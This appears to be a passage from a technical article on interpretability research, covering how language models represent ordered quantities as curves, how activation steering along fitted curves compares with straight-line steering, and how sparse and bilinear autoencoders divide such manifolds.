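Gurnee and colleagues first studied the task with a learned dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of them responded to different ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. For most counts, two of the ten were active at once. Together, the ten features reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

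The computation can also be described in terms of features. Features for the previous line's width and for the current count activate features for the distance to the end of the line. Together with a feature for the planned word "aluminum", these distance features activate a feature that predicts a line break. Geometrically, comparing the width with the count is a rotation of one curve relative to another.

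The researchers regard the feature-based and geometric descriptions as equally valid, but the feature-based one has many more parts and interactions, which they call a "complexity tax". They found the geometric description only after the feature-based one. Their initial attempts with probes and interventions failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They learned from the features which quantities to look for. For steps that depended on the meaning of the text, such as choosing the next word, they had only the feature-based description.

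### Steering along a curve

Researchers often steer a model by moving its activations in a straight line from one concept towards another. On the weekday circle, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday lies only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. Its direction is correct, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but no weekday produces a vector that short.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight paths with paths along fitted curves in Llama-3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They reduced the layer 28 activations to 64 principal components, averaged them for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. They then replaced the model's activation with points along each path from one answer to another.

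The table gives two measurements. The first is the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The second is how far the steered outputs strayed from the output curve, so lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
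| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, probability moved steadily through neighbouring answers, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

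Part of this advantage is built into the curve from Monday to Thursday, because it passes close to the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which we would expect to produce ordinary outputs. Both paths also start and end at the same points, so they differ only in between. The advantage therefore matters less to someone who just wants to change Monday to Thursday.

In the more informative reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to lie on the activation curve. The resulting paths followed the activation curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.75 compared with 0.32 for months. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

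Similar results held for surfaces. When the model learned a grid of arbitrary words from its prompt, steering could shift its position on the grid vertically with little horizontal change. In a separate model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, steering along a curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight path made it blurred or ambiguous.

In all these tasks, the order of the values was known in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested the method on concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, where it is unclear what the curve would be or how it would appear in the outputs.

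### How sparse autoencoders divide a manifold

A sparse autoencoder could represent the weekday circle with two latents, one for each axis. If each latent added a constant of 1 before its ReLU and the decoder subtracted it, they would reconstruct all seven days exactly. But both latents would be active for every day, and even when the text mentioned no day. Seven latents, one per day, would reconstruct the days equally well with only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours dividing the circle into separate pieces.

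*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases. An autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. It shatters the manifold if different latents respond to nearly separate regions. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many latents overlap but no small group is enough to reconstruct the whole manifold.

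Researchers trained five designs of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B and tested how well small groups of latents reconstructed known manifolds. Reconstruction kept improving as the groups grew well beyond the number of linear dimensions each manifold occupied, so the manifolds were diluted across many latents. In the manifold for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who read the examples that most strongly activated one of these latents might describe it correctly and still miss the timeline it belongs to.

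This could also explain some of the disagreement between autoencoders trained from different random seeds, since the same curve can be divided in many ways. However, the features for character count were similar in dictionaries of different sizes, with some also split by line width. How much autoencoders disagree may therefore depend on the quantity represented and on the dictionary.

To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that affect each other's chance of being active. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent *i* is active and −1 if it is not, and fitted an Ising model, borrowed from physics:

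p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. A positive Jᵢⱼ means that two latents tend to be active together, and a negative Jᵢⱼ means that they tend to exclude each other, as latents for different weekdays would. Either a positive or a negative coupling can indicate that two latents share a manifold. In a comparison using colours, days and temperatures, the latents formed much clearer groups when grouped by these couplings than by the similarity of their directions.

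The method recovered known manifolds without labels and found a new one that represents degrees of uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround. Latents that respond to a mixture of things blur the couplings, and latents can be grouped well only if the autoencoder divided the manifold reasonably cleanly.

### Latents that respond to a whole circle

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, change the latents themselves. Instead of one inner product, a latent in a bilinear autoencoder uses a weighted sum of squared inner products:

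z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

For the weekday circle, a latent with two perpendicular directions, each with weight 1, gives z = cos² + sin² = 1 for every day. The latent detects that a weekday is present, and the two inner products show which one it is.

In the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 language model, latents that combined several directions reconstructed activations better than latents with only one. Five dimensions were enough to describe the response of most of these combined latents well. Separate training runs with similar sparsity penalties found overall subspaces that were more than 90% similar, but their individual latents agreed only 15% to 50%. Bilinear latents therefore do not solve the problem of dictionaries differing between training runs.

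Squaring also discards the overall sign of the activation vector. In the three-feature example, B alone gives (−1, 0), and A and C together give (1, 0). Every bilinear latent has the same value for both inputs, although a linear readout can separate them. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether removing or changing their latents affects a model's behaviour as expected.

### What a curve leaves open

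Researchers found most of these curves by choosing a quantity in advance, sorting inputs by it, and averaging the activations over everything else. The averages show how the activations vary with that quantity, but the network may use a correlated one instead. In ordinary text, for example, the number of characters on a line rises with the number of tokens. This method is also likely to miss quantities that nobody thinks to sort by, so unsupervised methods would be valuable even if they were less precise.

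Separate features can also produce a ring. In the three-feature example, the six places other than the centre are evenly spaced around a circle. A researcher who expected a cyclic quantity with six values could assign one value to each place, even though three on-or-off features produced them all. As with the islands on a neighbour map, knowing how often each place occurs would help to distinguish the two explanations.

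A curve also does not identify the units or weights that produce it, because rotating the axes leaves its shape unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues had to analyse individual attention heads to learn that the model builds the count by splitting the computation between them.

### When one direction is enough

If a concept is simply present or absent, it may not lie along a curve, and the difference between the average activations with and without it gives a usable direction. Bhalla and colleagues treat a feature with a single direction as a special case of a manifold, in which the activations move along a straight ray as the feature becomes stronger. Dooms and colleagues report that the dominant concepts in their model are often approximately linear.

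Single directions are also much easier to work with, because a researcher needs only examples with and without the concept, not an ordered set of values. Wurgaft and colleagues cite 2025 work by Eric Bigelow and others, who found that when a single direction represents a concept well, steering along it raises the concept's log-probability linearly. A researcher can check whether a single direction is enough by collecting inputs in which the concept is present to different degrees. If the activations for these inputs stay close to the line between the average activations with and without the concept, fitting a curve adds little.
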